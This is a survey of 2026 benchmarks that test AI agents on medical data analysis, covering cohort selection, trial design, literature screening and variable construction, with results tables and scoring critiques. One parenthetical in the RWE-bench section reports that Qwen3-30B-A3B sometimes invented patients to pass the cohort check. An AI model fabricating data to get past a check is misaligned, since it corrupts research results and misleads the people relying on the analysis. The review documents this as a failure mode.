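Success fell as the number of fields rose. Li and colleagues made a separate hard subset from the 32 tasks with at least nine fields, which have 12 on average. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4 with a scaffold called RWEAgent, succeeded in 39.9% of all tasks but only 22.9% of the hard ones, which implies about 44% of the other 130. It did about as well on individual fields in the hard subset as overall, though. It answered 72.6% of the multiple-choice questions there correctly, compared with 71.2% overall, and 59.0% of its ratios were aligned, compared with 60.3%. Its extra failures therefore came mostly from having more fields to get right. This was less true of OpenAI's o4-mini, whose share of aligned ratios dropped from 51.4% overall to 40.3% in the hard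 subset.

The assumption of independence is wrong, however. Claude Sonnet 4 got roughly 60% of the fields right in the hard subset. If the fields were independent, it would have succeeded in about 1% of nine-field tasks (0.6^9) and in even fewer of the longer ones. Its actual success rate was more than 20 times as high.

One reason is that all the fields in a task depend on the same cohort and the same derived variables. An agent that selects the right patients has a good chance on every field, while one that misreads the exclusion criteria may get most of them wrong. Some fields also test nearly the same thing. If the confidence interval of an odds ratio excludes 1, the p-value is normally below 0.05, so an agent that gets one right will almost always get the other right. The multiple-choice questions add to the dependence because one wrong choice makes all the linked fields fail.

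*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), which tested agents on social-science papers, found that the strength of this dependence varies between agents. Some, such as Codex with GPT-5.4, tended to do well on all of a paper's tables once they had reproduced one. For others, success on one table was less closely related to success on the rest. Two agents with the same share of correct fields can therefore have quite different success rates, and the agent whose errors are concentrated in a few tasks will have the higher rate.

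### Results by model and scaffold

Li and colleagues tested six models with up to three scaffolds and ran every task three times. MLAB, which came from research on machine-learning experiments, makes the model write out a reflection, a plan and a fact check before each action. OpenHands is a general coding agent with its own planning and memory. The team adapted RWEAgent from an earlier agent for health records. When a run's history gets too long, RWEAgent uses a second model to summarize its decisions, findings and files.

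All figures in the table are percentages.

| Scaffold | Model | Choices correct | Ratios aligned | p-values matched | Success rate | Success rate, hard subset | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWEAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.2 | 60.3 | 55.7 | 39.9 | 22.9 | 99.4 |
| RWEAgent | o4-mini | 66.4 | 51.4 | 48.0 | 35.2 | 19.8 | 80.5 |
| RWEAgent | GPT-4.1 | 62.9 | 47.0 | 45.4 | 30.9 | 20.9 | 88.1 |
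| RWEAgent | MiniMax-M2.1 | 61.9 | 49.3 | 47.0 | 30.4 | 19.8 | 95.1 |
| RWEAgent | GLM-4.7 | 62.0 | 48.9 | 46.6 | 29.6 | 12.5 | 93.6 |
| RWEAgent | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 18.8 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 31.9 |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.7 | 53.4 | 53.3 | 35.0 | 20.8 | 96.9 |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.1 | 59.8 | 47.5 | 47.6 | 29.4 | 18.8 | 91.4 |
| OpenHands | GPT-4.1 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 65.4 |
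| MLAB | Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.9 | 50.1 | 46.8 | 31.1 | 17.7 | 82.1 |
| MLAB | GPT-4.1 | 31.5 | 16.5 | 20.4 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 33.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4 came first with every scaffold. It completed nearly all its runs with RWEAgent, so most of its failures there were wrong answers. Unfinished runs were a bigger problem for o4-mini, which succeeded in 35.2% of all its runs but 44% of those it completed. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 40% of the runs it completed. With a better way of keeping it running, o4-mini might have matched Claude, although its unfinished runs may have been on harder tasks.

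Li and colleagues note that the proprietary models all beat the open ones with RWEAgent. This is true of the averages, but GPT-4.1's lead over MiniMax-M2.1 is half a percentage point, and the standard error of GPT-4.1's score alone is 1.9 points. The published standard errors also cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same 162 studies. If the scores are used to predict how an agent would do on other studies of this kind, the choice of studies adds about 4 points of uncertainty to a score near 40%.

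The scaffold mattered most for GPT-4.1, which succeeded in 30.9% of tasks with RWEAgent, 10.3% with MLAB and 1.2% with OpenHands. A team that tested only with OpenHands would have concluded that GPT-4.1 was useless for this work and MiniMax-M2.1 fairly capable, but with RWEAgent the two are indistinguishable. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate varied much less, from 31.1% to 39.9%, and MiniMax-M2.1 scored almost the same with both scaffolds it was tested with.

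RWEAgent's lead over the other two scaffolds calls for some caution, because Li and colleagues revised it after seeing the earlier agent struggle with long tasks in this setting and did not adapt the other two as thoroughly. Other models also contributed to the scores. MLAB uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to edit scripts, and RWEAgent uses GPT-4.1 to write memory summaries whichever model is under test, so the best result came from Claude Sonnet 4 working with GPT-4.1's summaries.

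#### Early stops and stalled runs

GPT-4.1 did poorly with OpenHands because the agent often submitted its first answers, asked whether it should continue, and ended the run. In one example, it built the cohort and submitted the mean age and the number of deaths after 28 and 60 days. It then listed the remaining statistical analyses and invited the user to check the cohort file before it moved on, but there was no user to reply.

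In ordinary use, someone would have typed "yes" when the model asked for approval, and pausing to ask after selecting the patients might be good practice. The 1.2% is therefore mainly evidence of how this model and scaffold behave without supervision, and only weak evidence of GPT-4.1's ability to analyse data.

The completion rate does not fully reflect this problem. GPT-4.1 completed 65.4% of its runs with OpenHands, about twice as many as with MLAB, but got almost nothing right. A run counts as complete once the agent has answered all the questions it can see. An agent that stops after the first batch may never have seen the rest, which probably explains why so many of these runs count as complete.

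With MLAB, GPT-4.1 mostly ran out of steps. It used an average of 80 of the 100 permitted steps, compared with 28 with RWEAgent. MLAB shortens the agent's memory of earlier steps, and GPT-4.1 repeatedly had to work out how to connect to the database.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, the smallest model, tended to give up instead. In one run with RWEAgent, it asked for a list of tables and got an empty reply because it had not connected properly. It concluded that nobody had loaded the data, looked for the files in a folder whose name was only a placeholder, and declared the study impossible. The workspace contained a working connection script and instructions for using it. (In some other runs, this model invented patients in order to get past the cohort check.)

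A line in the prompt telling the agent to continue without asking might have fixed most of the early stops in OpenHands, and a better memory fixed many of the stalls in MLAB. But Qwen3-30B-A3B already had RWEAgent's memory and a connection script, so it probably needed to be more capable.

#### Scaffolds for newer models

Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MedSkill-E²*, found large differences between scaffolds even with nine newer, more capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They ran each model in both Claude Code and Codex on 154 tasks, such as clinical calculations and screening abstracts for a review. Every task came with a skill, a file of instructions for that type of work, which the agent could open or ignore.

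The models averaged 26% in Claude Code and 50% in Codex, and one model's scores differed by 39 points between the two. When the prompt told the agents to read and follow the instructions, the averages rose to about 82% and differed by less than two points. So the two scaffolds differed mainly in how often models used the instructions they had. Qwen3-30B-A3B similarly failed to use its connection script.

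Hua and colleagues looked for tasks on which agents neglect their instructions, and most of the 154 tasks had passed a screening for this, so the gap on ordinary research tasks is probably smaller. Their result is still a good reason to test a model with more than one scaffold before drawing conclusions about it.

### What newer agents can do

All six models tested in RWE-bench date from 2025. Current models are much better at long coding tasks, so the best agents would probably score well above 39.9%. Nobody appears to have published a run with newer models, so how much higher they would score is unknown. Two other projects from 2026 tested newer models on similar work, but their scores are not comparable with RWE-bench scores.

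#### ProCARE

*ProCARE* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites RWE-bench but reports no results on it. ProCARE is a scaffold for observational studies. It first builds a profile of the data, which records what each table contains, how the tables are linked, how much data is missing, and which dates can mark the start of follow-up. A language model then turns the research goal into a structured plan, and a program rejects any plan that uses tables or fields not in the profile. After the model writes and runs the code, other programs check for violations of the plan and send the model a list of repairs. The final report includes a factual statement only if the system can link it to a result and to the code behind that result.

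Fan and colleagues tested ProCARE on 36 tasks using one hospital's records of 1,295 liver-cancer patients, which are spread over 54 linked tables. The tasks are 12 research questions, each in three versions. The vaguest version of one question is only a request to analyze recurrence after surgery. The second includes suggestions to count time from the date of surgery and to compare groups with different baseline risks. The most detailed version lists the fields for the surgery, recurrence and follow-up dates.

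Some requests can't be met. One asks about the severity and causes of side effects, but the table that should hold these details is empty. The right response is to report only how many patients had any side effect, which another table records. RWE-bench has no tasks of this kind because researchers have already completed every study in it.

The table gives the share of tasks in which the code ran successfully. It also gives the share of factual statements in the reports that the scorer could trace to evidence, and the share that it found unsupported.

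| System | Code ran | Statements traced | Statements unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProCARE with Gemini 3 Pro | 92% | 90% | 6% |
| Codex | 89% | 69% | 14% |
| Claude Code | 86% | 66% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a data profile, error reports and repair attempts | 79% | 65% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 13% | 36% | 27% |

The difference between the last two rows is another large scaffold effect. Gemini 3 Pro rarely produced working code by itself, but it did in most tasks when given a description of the data and a chance to fix its errors. ProCARE's further advantage is mainly in the reports. Its lead over Codex in producing code that runs is about one task in 36.

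The choice of model mattered less with ProCARE. Across ten models, the share of tasks with working code ranged from 80% for an open Qwen model to 97% for Claude Opus 4.5. ProCARE did worse on 18 further tasks with three public datasets. Its code ran in 58% to 64% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 52% to 60% for Claude Code.

None of this shows how often ProCARE gets the right answer, because the tasks have no published effect estimates to compare with. The scorer instead checks whether a study is well-formed and whether its report is faithful to its own output. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a study can pass these checks without adequately controlling for confounding. The comparison may also favour ProCARE, because the scorer checks for the kind of links between statements and evidence that ProCARE was built to produce. The team tried to reduce this advantage by reconstructing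 such links for the other systems. They also had five experts review ProCARE's output, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the automatic ones.

RWE-bench has the opposite limitation. It compares the agent's results with published ones but doesn't score a written report, so an agent could obtain the right odds ratio and draw an unjustified conclusion from it without losing points. Running ProCARE on RWE-bench would show whether its checks also make its results more accurate.

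#### SEER-Repro

In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat 20 published studies based on SEER, the US national cancer registry. They call this set of studies SEER-Repro and split its results into 901 findings and 2,190 individual claims, such as the mean age at diagnosis in one group of patients. A numerical claim counted as reproduced if the agent's figure was within 5% of the published one, and as close if within 10%.

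This is a much stricter standard for numbers than regulatory alignment. If the published odds ratio were 1.20, an answer of 1.12 would count as close, while 2.9 and the unadjusted 2.3 would fail.

The agent reproduced 77.4% of the claims. The figure is high partly because the agent had the whole paper, including the results, so it could tell when an attempt was wrong and try another reading of the methods until the numbers agreed. In RWE-bench, the agent has to commit to an answer without knowing how close it is. Another reason is that many of the SEER papers report rates and trends, which require less statistical adjustment than estimating the effect of a treatment.

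Here too, the score depends heavily on the unit of scoring. The agent reproduced 77.4% of the claims but only 64% of the findings in full, since a finding often contains several claims. It did not reproduce any paper completely, so it would have scored zero under a rule like the one in RWE-bench, applied to every number in the paper. It came closest with a study of bone cancer, reproducing 187 of 188 claims.

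Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also classified the 420 claims that the agent failed to reproduce.

| Cause | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data unavailable or since revised | 251 | 59.8% |
| Errors by the agent | 48 | 11.4% |
| Analysis not fully described in the paper | 47 | 11.2% |
| Original software unavailable | 28 | 6.7% |
| Cause unclear | 26 | 6.2% |
| Probable errors in the scoring | 20 | 4.8% |

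Only 48 of the 2,190 claims, about 2%, failed because of a known mistake by the agent, such as selecting the wrong patients. A language model made the first classification and the team reviewed it, so the exact shares are uncertain, but missing data were clearly the main obstacle. The registry has changed over the decades, and researchers can no longer obtain some of the patient groups that older papers used.

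RWE-bench avoids most of this problem by using one release of one database. Incomplete descriptions still affect it, and Li and colleagues give no comparable breakdown of why completed runs failed. In some of the failures, the agent may therefore have followed the protocol correctly but chosen differently from the original researchers where the protocol left a choice open. Giving several experienced analysts the same protocols, without the results, would show how many failures have this cause. Without this human baseline, it is impossible to say how far 39.9% is from the best achievable score.

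## Designing a study, selecting patients and constructing variables

RWE-bench leaves out study design and scores only a study's results, so a failure is hard to trace to the earlier step that caused it. Several newer benchmarks test one early stage at a time, which makes failures easier to locate.

### Choosing a trial design

A phase I trial looks for a suitable dose of a new drug. In cancer research, patients usually join in small groups, and the statistical design determines whether the next group gets a higher, lower or unchanged dose. Under the traditional 3+3 design, doctors treat three patients at one dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and if two or three do, the dose is too high. A newer design, BOIN (Bayesian optimal interval), uses the rate of severe side effects among everyone treated at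 the current dose. If the target rate is 30%, the dose goes up when the observed rate is below about 24% and down when it is above about 36%.

Past trials make a poor answer key for choosing a trial design because the standards have changed. Trials used to look for the highest dose that patients could tolerate. The US Food and Drug Administration, through its Project Optimus initiative, now wants them to weigh a dose's benefit as well as its safety. *TrialDesignBench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a decision tree based on how experienced statisticians choose a design, applied to 617 early-phase cancer trials with public protocols. Each path through the tree leads to a class of similar designs, and a model gets credit for naming any design in the right class. Experts then reviewed the assigned designs. Of 51 trials first assigned a design for finding the doses of two drugs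 at once, they moved 31 to single-drug designs.

One question in the tree is whether side effects may appear too late to guide the next dose. Suppose doctors must observe each patient for 28 days and a new patient joins every 7 days. The ratio of the observation period to the time between patients is 4. If the protocol doesn't say whether the next dose has to wait, a ratio of 4 or more calls for TITE-BOIN, a version of BOIN that can use incomplete observations. If a new patient joined every 14 days, the ratio would be 2 and ordinary BOIN would be enough.

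The models answer from the prompt alone, without tools. Tang and colleagues varied what the prompt contained. The "inferred factors" in the table are facts the protocol doesn't state outright but an expert can work out, such as the ratio in the example. The figures are averages across Claude Opus 5, GPT-5, o3, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
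|---|---|---|
| Background and aims of the trial | 43.6% | 22.5% |
| The above and recorded details, such as the observation period | 61.4% | 30.7% |
| Recorded details and inferred factors | 80.6% | 53.1% |
| Recorded details and the decision tree | 71.5% | 54.7% |
| Recorded details, inferred factors and the decision tree | 86.8% | 72.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes. It matters here because 425 of the 617 trials belong to one class, which contains both BOIN and 3+3. A model that always named this class would be right 69% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be under 20%. Given only the background, Llama 4 Maverick scored 74.9%, three times Claude Opus 5's score. Its balanced accuracy was only 21.9%, so it probably named the most common class almost every time.

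Tang and colleagues attribute the models' errors to two causes: the models fail to work out the unrecorded factors, and they don't reason through the choice in the right order. Supplying the factors raised balanced accuracy by 22 points, and supplying a decision tree raised it by 24. The evidence for the first cause is stronger, because plain accuracy rose by 19 points with the factors but only 10 with the tree. Plain accuracy is less affected by small classes. Two of the classes contain one trial each and a third contains four, so a correct answer on a single trial can raise balanced accuracy by about 15 points.

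Even with both kinds of help, the models got 13% of the trials wrong, though Claude Opus 5 missed fewer than 5%. The question about late side effects caused most of the mistakes. A high score means that a model agrees with one team's decision tree, but it doesn't show that the model's design would find a better dose. Choosing a class of design is also a small part of writing a protocol.

### Finding earlier studies

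Researchers planning a study also need to know what earlier studies found. A systematic review collects every study that meets a set of criteria, and a meta-analysis combines their results statistically. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from 422 published meta-analyses. The system being tested gets the research question and must find the relevant articles among 140,585, decide which qualify, and write a report. The answer key consists of the studies in the published meta-analysis that the team could match to a PubMed record.

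Selecting the right articles was harder than finding candidates. On the 86 test questions, the best search tool placed 91.7% of the right articles in its top 200. But a typical top 200 had about 17 right articles and 183 others, many of them on the same topic but with the wrong patients, comparison or type of study. After reading all 200 titles and abstracts in one pass, the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, listed only 51.2% of the right articles in its report. Two research agents that ran their own repeated searches with GPT-5.4 found 30.3% and 27.2%. They listed about five articles per question, compared with about 20 in the answer key, but three quarters of those they listed were right.

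To see whether the search was the problem, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the right articles. It still listed just 48.0% of them, about the same as before. This may be partly because a model writing a report cites a few representative studies instead of all of them. But a scaffold that made GPT-5.4 accept or reject each article separately also lost about half of the right articles it had found. Some of these decisions require the full text, and the models saw only abstracts. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a system can combine the studies' results statistically, the step that makes a review a meta-analysis.

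Models may be more useful as a first filter for human reviewers. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) tested 22 open models on the records from one real review. The models screened much better when the prompt spelled out the reasons for including and excluding a study. A vote among the best configurations found every relevant record in the test portion and reduced the number that people had to read by about 90%, but Zabaleta and Lin had picked the voting rule on those same records. When they applied it to the rest, it rejected 36,816 records, and two of the 500 they checked were relevant. If that rate holds throughout, the vote missed about 150 relevant records, compared with the 1,819 in the final set. This estimate is rough because it depends on two records, but it suggests a recall nearer 90% than 100%.

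Agents that can search the open web may find the published review a question is based on. Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, gave four open models questions from recent reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for its careful reviews of medical evidence. The agents averaged between 0.84 and 0.90 out of 1 when they could find the review, and between 0.32 and 0.57 when Gumus hid it and limited the search to earlier articles. Gumus drafted the scoring rubrics, and physicians are still reviewing them. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, also hid Cochrane reviews, and their best agent scored 0.337 on a measure that combines correctness and completeness. Access to the review raised scores by at most 0.17 in their tests, so agents can do badly even when the answer is available to them.

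### Selecting patients

A study plan that sounds sensible can still fail when someone has to turn "patients with type 2 diabetes" into database codes. *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* (Zhang, Heckmann and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with 46 protocols for studies of drugs and diseases in routine health data. GPT-4o usually described the design and follow-up well, but no model matched more than 28.6% of the protocols' codes in any coding system. The models are old and could not look up codes in a database.

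An agent with database access can look up codes, but it must still decide which tables to use. At the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, the core of the record system alone has more than 150 tables and 2,000 documented fields. One table may hold prescriptions and another the doses that nurses gave. A query on the wrong table runs without error and returns a plausible list of patients.

*VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces VTBenchmark, a benchmark for virtual trials, in which researchers plan a comparison of treatments as if it were a randomised trial but carry it out with existing records. The team wrote 24 protocols and set each in four synthetic databases. The simplest has 32 tables with clear contents. Two have 128 tables each, one with several competing sources for the same clinical event and the other with confusing dates and formats. The largest has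 1,024 tables, and the agent may have to link four of them just to identify a patient.

For each protocol, the agent must deliver five outputs:

- a list of candidate patients with their treatment group and start date
- a yes or no for each patient on each eligibility condition
- the final list of eligible patients
- the number of patients who meet each condition
- the number left after each condition in turn

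All five have to match the answer key. Checking only the final count would be too lenient, since two cohorts of 920 patients can contain different people. The program must also give the right results on a copy of the database with new patient numbers, so an agent can't just write down the answer. After the first attempt, one requirement changes, such as the source of the treatment data, and the agent revises its work.

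#### Results with and without guidance

Li, Feng and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 four levels of help in the same scaffold. The written procedures explain recurring operations, such as distinguishing drugs a patient received from those a doctor only ordered. The table shows how many of the revised attempts were completely correct.

| Help available | Simple database | Three complex databases |
|---|---|---|
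| Tools for looking up tables and columns | 33 of 48 | 0 of 144 |
| Data dictionary and other descriptions as well | 13 of 48 | 0 of 144 |
| Written procedures, which the agent searches itself | 45 of 48 | 87 of 144 |
| The same procedures, supplied at the stage that needs them | 44 of 48 | 137 of 144 |

In the complex databases, the agent failed completely without written procedures and worked mostly correctly with them. Changing the timing so that the agent received each procedure when it needed it raised the success rate from 60% to 95%. It made no difference in the simple database, where an agent has few ways to choose the wrong table.

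The two zeros don't show that GPT-5.1 can't select patients. The team deliberately put several plausible sources in the databases. Without the procedures, the agent may have had no way to know which one the hospital considers correct, and a newly hired analyst would have to ask. The team also ran GPT-5.1 with extended reasoning switched off, and newer models would probably do better.

Even with the best guidance, revision across all four databases corrected 19 wrong or incomplete results but spoiled 11 that had been correct.

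Other scaffolds had trouble with the largest database even though they could use the same procedures. HealthFlow, an existing agent system that the team adapted to these tasks, produced a program that ran in 41 of 48 attempts, but only one attempt was completely correct. In 23 of the others, the program ran without error but returned no patients, although the correct cohort was not empty. The team's own scaffold got 44 of 48 right. The size of the gap is uncertain because the same team built one system and adapted the other, but the empty cohorts clearly show that a program can run without error and still select the wrong patients.

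#### Finding the right tables

The second part of VTBenchmark has 90 tasks and tests only whether the agent can choose the right tables. Of these tasks, 55 are based on published studies and 35 on requests from Mayo Clinic researchers. The agent sees a catalogue of 1,024 tables, of which 35 hold the clinical data and 989 are distractors. It must name the tables needed for each eligibility condition and treatment group. Recall is the share of the right tables that it names, and an unusable answer counts as zero.

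| Model | Recall without procedures | Recall with procedures | Usable answers without | Usable answers with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 48.9% | 63.6% | 97.0% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.3% | 44.4% | 35.9% | 95.9% |
| MedGo, a medical model | 4.9% | 18.0% | 22.2% | 51.1% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B gained the most, largely because it finished the task more often. When it did finish, it found about 31% of the right tables without procedures and 46% with them (recall divided by the share of usable answers). GPT-5.1 nearly always finished, so almost all of its gain came from choosing better tables. MedGo finished only half of its attempts even with procedures, and medical models also had trouble on RWE-bench.

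The team also tried 13 real requests for which Mayo Clinic analysts had already written code. The agent named 60.7% of the tables in the analysts' code with procedures and 26.6% without them. Neither figure is a fair measure of accuracy, because doctors had changed their requests while the analysts worked, and the agent saw only the original version. On MIMIC-IV, the agent got all eight test tasks right, but the team had developed the procedures on those same tasks.

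### Constructing variables

After selecting patients, the researcher needs their derived variables. Even a directly measured quantity can be hard to find. *EMR-AGENT* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of heart rate, which is item number 211 in an older version of MIMIC but has its own column in eICU. A severity score is harder to obtain because it combines many such quantities under rules that the database doesn't contain.

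SOFA, for instance, gives zero to four points for each of six organ systems. The points for breathing depend on the oxygen pressure in the blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A ratio of 150 gets three points if the patient is on a ventilator and two if not. To score breathing, an agent has to find the blood result, pair it with an oxygen setting recorded at about the same time, and work out from other entries whether the ventilator was running. It also needs a rule for missing tests, which are commonly given zero points, as if the organ were healthy. The schema, meaning the list of tables and columns, shows where some of these numbers are, but not how to pair them or what to do about gaps.

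*M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tests how well agents construct variables from patient records. It has 28 tasks, 26 on MIMIC-IV and two on eICU, covering 15 kinds of variable, including SOFA, kidney injury, ventilation and urine output. The agent can use some intermediate results, such as a ready-made table of antibiotics, in 11 tasks, but has to start from the original records in the other 17. The answer key comes mostly from public code that researchers already use, so the score measures agreement with that code rather than clinical correctness.

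#### The reward formula

The agent submits a table with one row for each patient stay, drug order or time window. The score, which Ill and colleagues call the reward, is the average share of matching values over the scored columns:

reward = (1 ÷ number of scored columns) × sum over columns of [matching values ÷ (rows in the answer key + extra rows + duplicate rows)].

In the invented example below, the answer key has four intensive-care stays and two scored columns.

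| Stay | Breathing points: key | Breathing points: agent | Total SOFA: key | Total SOFA: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Not in the key | 1 | Not in the key | 4 |

The agent overlooked the ventilator in stay 3, so both values are wrong. In stay 2 it made a mistake with another organ, so only the total is wrong. It also included a fifth stay that doesn't belong, which raises the denominator from 4 to 5. The first column scores 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, the second 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, and the reward is 0.5. Without the extra stay, the reward would be 0.625.

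The reward gives partial credit, so Ill and colleagues also report strict passes. For a strict pass, the table must have all the required columns and rows, and every scored column must reach a minimum share of matching values, which ranges from 85% to 100% depending on the task.

#### With and without written procedures

In the main experiment, GPT 5.4 Mini and GPT 5.5 ran in Codex. Each model attempted every task five times with only the instruction and the database, and five times when also given a written procedure. Two clinicians had reviewed each procedure, which gives the rules, item numbers, time windows and treatment of missing values, but no code or answers.

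The procedure for suspected infection shows how much detail this involves. It requires an antibiotic and a culture (a laboratory test for bacteria), with the culture taken at most 72 hours before or 24 hours after the antibiotic was started. If a culture has a date but no time, the window becomes three days before to one day after. If several cultures qualify, the procedure uses the earliest one taken before the antibiotic, or the earliest one taken after it if there were none before. Someone who knew only the medical definition would have to guess how to handle missing times and multiple cultures.

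| Model | Reward without procedure | Reward with procedure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 0.639 | 0.802 | 0.162 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.767 | 0.876 | 0.109 |
| Average | 0.703 | 0.839 | 0.136 |

Scores improved on 26 of the 28 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the average gain was 0.085 to 0.191. The smaller model with a procedure did better than the larger model without one. In a later repetition, two Claude models gained 0.120 on average. Most of GPT 5.4 Mini's gain remained after the database tables were renamed or rearranged.

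The gains varied widely. The reward for calculating urine output from the original records rose from 0.37 to 0.84, while the reward for calculating SOFA from the same records rose only from 0.81 to 0.85. SOFA is hard to derive from the schema, but public code for it has existed for years, and the models had probably learned much of that code in training.

#### Which part of the procedure helps

A longer prompt might help just by making the agent more careful, so Ill and colleagues ran several controls. On ten tasks, they gave the agent either a procedure for the wrong task or the code behind the answer key. On a partly overlapping set of eight tasks, they gave it the complete rules but left out the database-specific item numbers and directions.

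| What the agent received | Reward on ten tasks | Reward on eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 0.553 | 0.606 |
| Procedure for a different task | 0.554 | Not tested |
| Complete rules only | Not tested | 0.767 |
| Full written procedure | 0.833 | 0.792 |
| Code behind the answer key | 0.837 | Not tested |

Giving the agent the wrong procedure had no effect, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. The complete rules alone added 0.162, and the database directions added only another 0.024, which could be chance, so most of the benefit came from telling the agent exactly what to calculate. Low scores without a procedure can therefore reflect a failure to guess the benchmark's conventions, since an agent that chose a different but reasonable time window would lose points.

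Some tasks differed from the average. For ventilation, the rules alone didn't help, while the full procedure raised the reward from 0.54 to 0.78. For suspected infection, the rules alone scored higher than the full procedure (0.93 vs. 0.82). The team had selected the control tasks partly because procedures had helped there before, so the breakdown may not hold for all 28 tasks.

#### Strict passes

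Only 25 of the 280 runs with a procedure passed strictly, compared with 13 of 280 without one, so a reward of 0.839 doesn't mean that 84% of the variables were ready to use. In most failed runs, the agent returned the right rows but got too many values wrong. The procedures hardly changed which rows the agents returned.

The standard is strict, since some tasks require every scored value to match across hundreds of thousands of rows. But agents can meet it with enough information. On the ten control tasks, 49 of 100 runs passed when the agent had the code that produced the answer key, compared with 7 of 100 when it had the written procedure, although the average rewards were almost identical. If a research team already has tested code for a variable, giving the agent that code is clearly better than giving it a written procedure.

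Mistakes also carry over from one variable to the next. Under Sepsis-3, the current definition, patients have sepsis if they have a suspected infection and a SOFA score of at least two points, so an error in either variable can put the wrong patients in the cohort. When agents had to identify these patients from the original records, they scored 0.36 without a procedure and 0.39 with one. RWE-bench gives agents ready-made tables of derived variables, and they would probably complete fewer studies if they had to build those tables themselves.

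## Analysing patient data and building prediction models

The first benchmarks for analysing patient data supplied data that people had already prepared, so they tested programming more than research. In newer ones, the agent has to assemble the data itself or build a model that predicts patient outcomes.

### Coding tests on prepared data

*Can Large Language Models Replace Data Scientists in Biomedical Research?* (Wang, Danek and colleagues, 2024) introduced BioDSBench, a set of 293 coding tasks from 39 published studies. The data come from cBioPortal, a public collection of clinical and genetic records from cancer patients. The team split each study into steps, such as summarising the patients, finding common mutations and comparing survival between groups. For each step, the model receives a question of 50 to 100 words, a description of the tables and the code for the previous steps.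 It then writes the next piece of code, in Python for 128 tasks and in R for 165. A program runs the code on test cases, and the task counts as solved only if the code passes all of them.

Six models from 2024 solved only 5% to 15% of the hard Python tasks at the first attempt. Those scores are long out of date, but the effect of extra help is still informative. Giving the models a step-by-step analysis plan written by people raised accuracy from 35.3% to 56.6%. Letting them revise their code after a failed attempt raised it from 34.3% to 45.5%. The second gain is partly artificial, because the feedback included test case results, which a researcher with a new question would not have. Revision mostly fixed code that crashed, so a larger share of the remaining failures were programs that ran but gave a wrong result.

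This preparation removes most of the decisions in a study. The question specifies what to compute and in what form, and the table description lists the columns and their common values. The model also starts every task from correct code, so a mistake in selecting patients can't affect the survival comparison two steps later. Starting from correct code makes it easier to see which steps a model can program.

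Real requests are often vaguer. The example on the project page of BioDSA, the same group's software for such analyses, is a request to group patients by their mutations so that survival differs as much as possible between groups. This would be very hard to score with test cases because many groupings would be acceptable. Some groups might also differ in survival only by chance.

*BioDSA-1K* (2025) contains 1,029 tasks, drawn from more than 300 studies, in which an agent has to decide whether the data support a hypothesis. It scores whether the decision is right, whether the evidence fits the conclusion, whether the reasoning is correct and whether the code runs. Some of the hypotheses can't be tested with the data provided. For example, no agent could test whether a mutation predicts the response to a drug if the tables don't record who took it.

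These cases matter because the hypotheses come from the conclusions of published studies and are phrased as positive statements. An agent that always answered "supported" might therefore get many decisions right without analysing anything.

### Repeating a survival analysis

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Keane and colleagues (2026) followed an agent through a whole analysis and checked each stage separately. They used an open dataset from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London on 7,802 eyes with a form of macular degeneration, which damages central vision. Doctors treat this form with repeated injections into the eye. The original researchers had published their data and R script, so the team could compare the agent's code with the original line by line.

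The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a chatbot, as a coding agent and in a more autonomous mode called Cowork. In nine runs it only proposed research questions. In another nine it received the outcomes to study, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. In the last nine it received a detailed plan based on the published methods.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Proposing questions | 18 questions, which reviewers rated 4.2 out of 5 for importance and 3.0 for novelty |
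| Writing an analysis plan | Right statistical methods in all nine plans |
| Selecting eyes without a supplied plan | 184 eyes missing in seven of nine runs |
| Kaplan–Meier estimates | Nearly identical to each other in all 17 completed runs |
| Cox regression | Wrong hazard ratio in at least five of the 17 runs |
| Copying results into text | Accurate in nearly all runs |
| Interpreting the results | Fully satisfactory in eight of 17 summaries, with serious errors in two |

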